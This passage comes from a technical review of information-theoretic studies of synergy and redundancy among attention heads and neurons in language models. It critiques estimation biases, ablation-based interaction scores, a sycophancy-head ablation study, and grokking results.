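2. For every pair of heads, they decomposed the information that the two current lengths give about the next two. With four kinds of information at each time, there are 16 terms. They used the term that is synergistic at both times and the one that is redundant at both.
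3. They averaged each head's scores over all its partners and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and those in early and late layers were the most redundant. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite when the comparison used experts (subnetworks that the model selects for each token) instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, which has published checkpoints from throughout training, the pattern was absent at first and developed gradually.

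The definition of redundancy may distort these scores. Suppose two heads each hold a random bit that never changes, and the two bits are independent. Together they predict 2 bits of the future, and each predicts 1 bit alone. The definition above counts 1 bit as redundant, although the heads predict different things, so the other bit has to count as synergy. In the 16-term version, the term for lasting synergy comes to 2 bits, even though the heads are independent. Riedl and Rosas report that the study of attention heads, which Rosas also worked on, used this definition. The study itself describes a related one, which gives the same result in this example.

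A head could therefore rank as synergistic simply because the length of its output is easy to predict from one token to the next. Pairing heads recorded on different prompts would show how much of the score arises this way, but the main text doesn't include this control.

The interventions provide stronger evidence. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. But the synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random ones come from the whole model, so the heads' layers, rather than their synergy, could explain the effect. Comparing high- and low-synergy heads within the same layer would help distinguish these explanations.

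Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also trained only half the heads of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs per condition. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the redundant half (by about 5). With supervised training on worked solutions, they found no significant difference between the halves.

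They acknowledge that the length of a vector is a crude summary of what a head computes. The method also considers only pairs. If a result depends on the parity of three heads, any two of them give no information about it. A full decomposition avoids this problem but is intractable for six or more variables, according to Riedl and Rosas.

### Removing heads in combination

Researchers can also study interactions by removing several heads and measuring the effect on the output. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) did this for ten heads in GPT-2 small in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once. They tested all 1,024 combinations of heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average, and scored each combination by the difference between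 the two names' logits.

For each pair of heads, they compared the gain from having both with the sum of the gains from having each alone, and they did this in each of the 256 settings of the other eight heads. The pair's synergy is the largest amount by which the joint gain exceeds the sum, and its redundancy is the largest amount by which the joint gain falls short.

Some heads detect that a name is repeated, and others, called S-inhibition heads, suppress the repeated name. One detector, an induction head, had an average synergy of 0.383 with the S-inhibition heads and a redundancy of only 0.003. With a second kind of detector, it had a synergy of 0 and a redundancy of 0.226. The redundancy between detectors makes sense because either can find the repetition, and so does the synergy with the S-inhibition heads, because finding the repetition helps only if another head acts on it.

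A pair's score depends on how one measures the output, though. Suppose two heads each raise the difference between the names' logits by 1, starting from zero. Their effects on this difference add exactly, so there is no interaction. But each head alone raises the probability of the right name from 50% to 73%, and both together raise it to only 88%, so the heads look redundant when measured in probabilities. Because a pair's score is the largest of 256 comparisons, it can also come from one unusual setting, and noise tends to increase it.

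Aghilar and colleagues also prove that standard pairwise interaction scores fail when the output is the parity of three inputs. Some of these scores are zero for every pair, and others are ¼ or −¼ for each pair, which gives the false impression of separate two-way interactions.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing two such heads together had 1.43 to 1.74 times the sum of the effects of removing each alone, which the paper classifies as synergy. It measures the effect of removing a single head by relative entropy, which grows with the square of the change when the change is small. If it uses the same measure for pairs, two heads with identical effects would give a ratio of 2, because removing both doubles the change and quadruples the relative entropy. Heads with unrelated effects would give a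 ratio of 1. The reported ratios fall between these values, so they could mean only that the heads do similar things.

### Too many outcomes and too few samples

Measuring dependence among three or more variables takes a lot of data because each added variable multiplies the number of possible joint outcomes. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) recorded which token each head attended to most at every position in 500 mathematics problems. Every group of three heads had a negative score, which means redundancy in this paper's convention.

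The sample seems to have been too small. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215 nats, the natural logarithm of 500. The calculation gives this value if each head produces a different sequence for every problem. The entropies for one, two or three heads then all equal ln 500, so the three-way score has to be negative, even if the heads are unrelated to each other.

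Bouchaffra also used the entropies and pairwise scores to choose which heads to remove from GPT-2. Removing 20% of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random removal. But when nearly all sequences are unique, a head's pairwise scores mostly reflect its own entropy, so this test provides little evidence about interactions.

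The O-information has similar problems. *Bias in O-Information Estimation* explains that small samples make entropy estimates too low, and that the resulting error in the O-information can be positive or negative. Suppose we toss 15 independent fair coins together 500 times. The true O-information is 0, but estimating it from the observed frequencies gives about −2.7 bits, which looks like synergy. With 20 coins, the estimate is about +2 bits, which looks like redundancy.

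These problems make it hard to compare results from different networks. *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia, 2022) found that redundancy dominated the first layer of a classifier and synergy dominated the last. But the last layers of the language models above were mostly redundant. The two studies used different measures, and the first compared neurons while the second compared attention heads.

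Results on grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data, are also mixed. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) searches groups of up to ten sets of neurons for the highest and lowest O-information, which tends to select groups with large estimation errors. Riedl and Rosas cite the paper as partial support for their conjecture that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy.

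*Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) instead reports a shift towards redundancy in a tensor network learning to classify pictures of clothing, at the same time as a sharp change in the network's entanglement. But it measures the O-information of the network's output scores, not of its internal parts. A network's outputs could become more redundant while its neurons become more synergistic.
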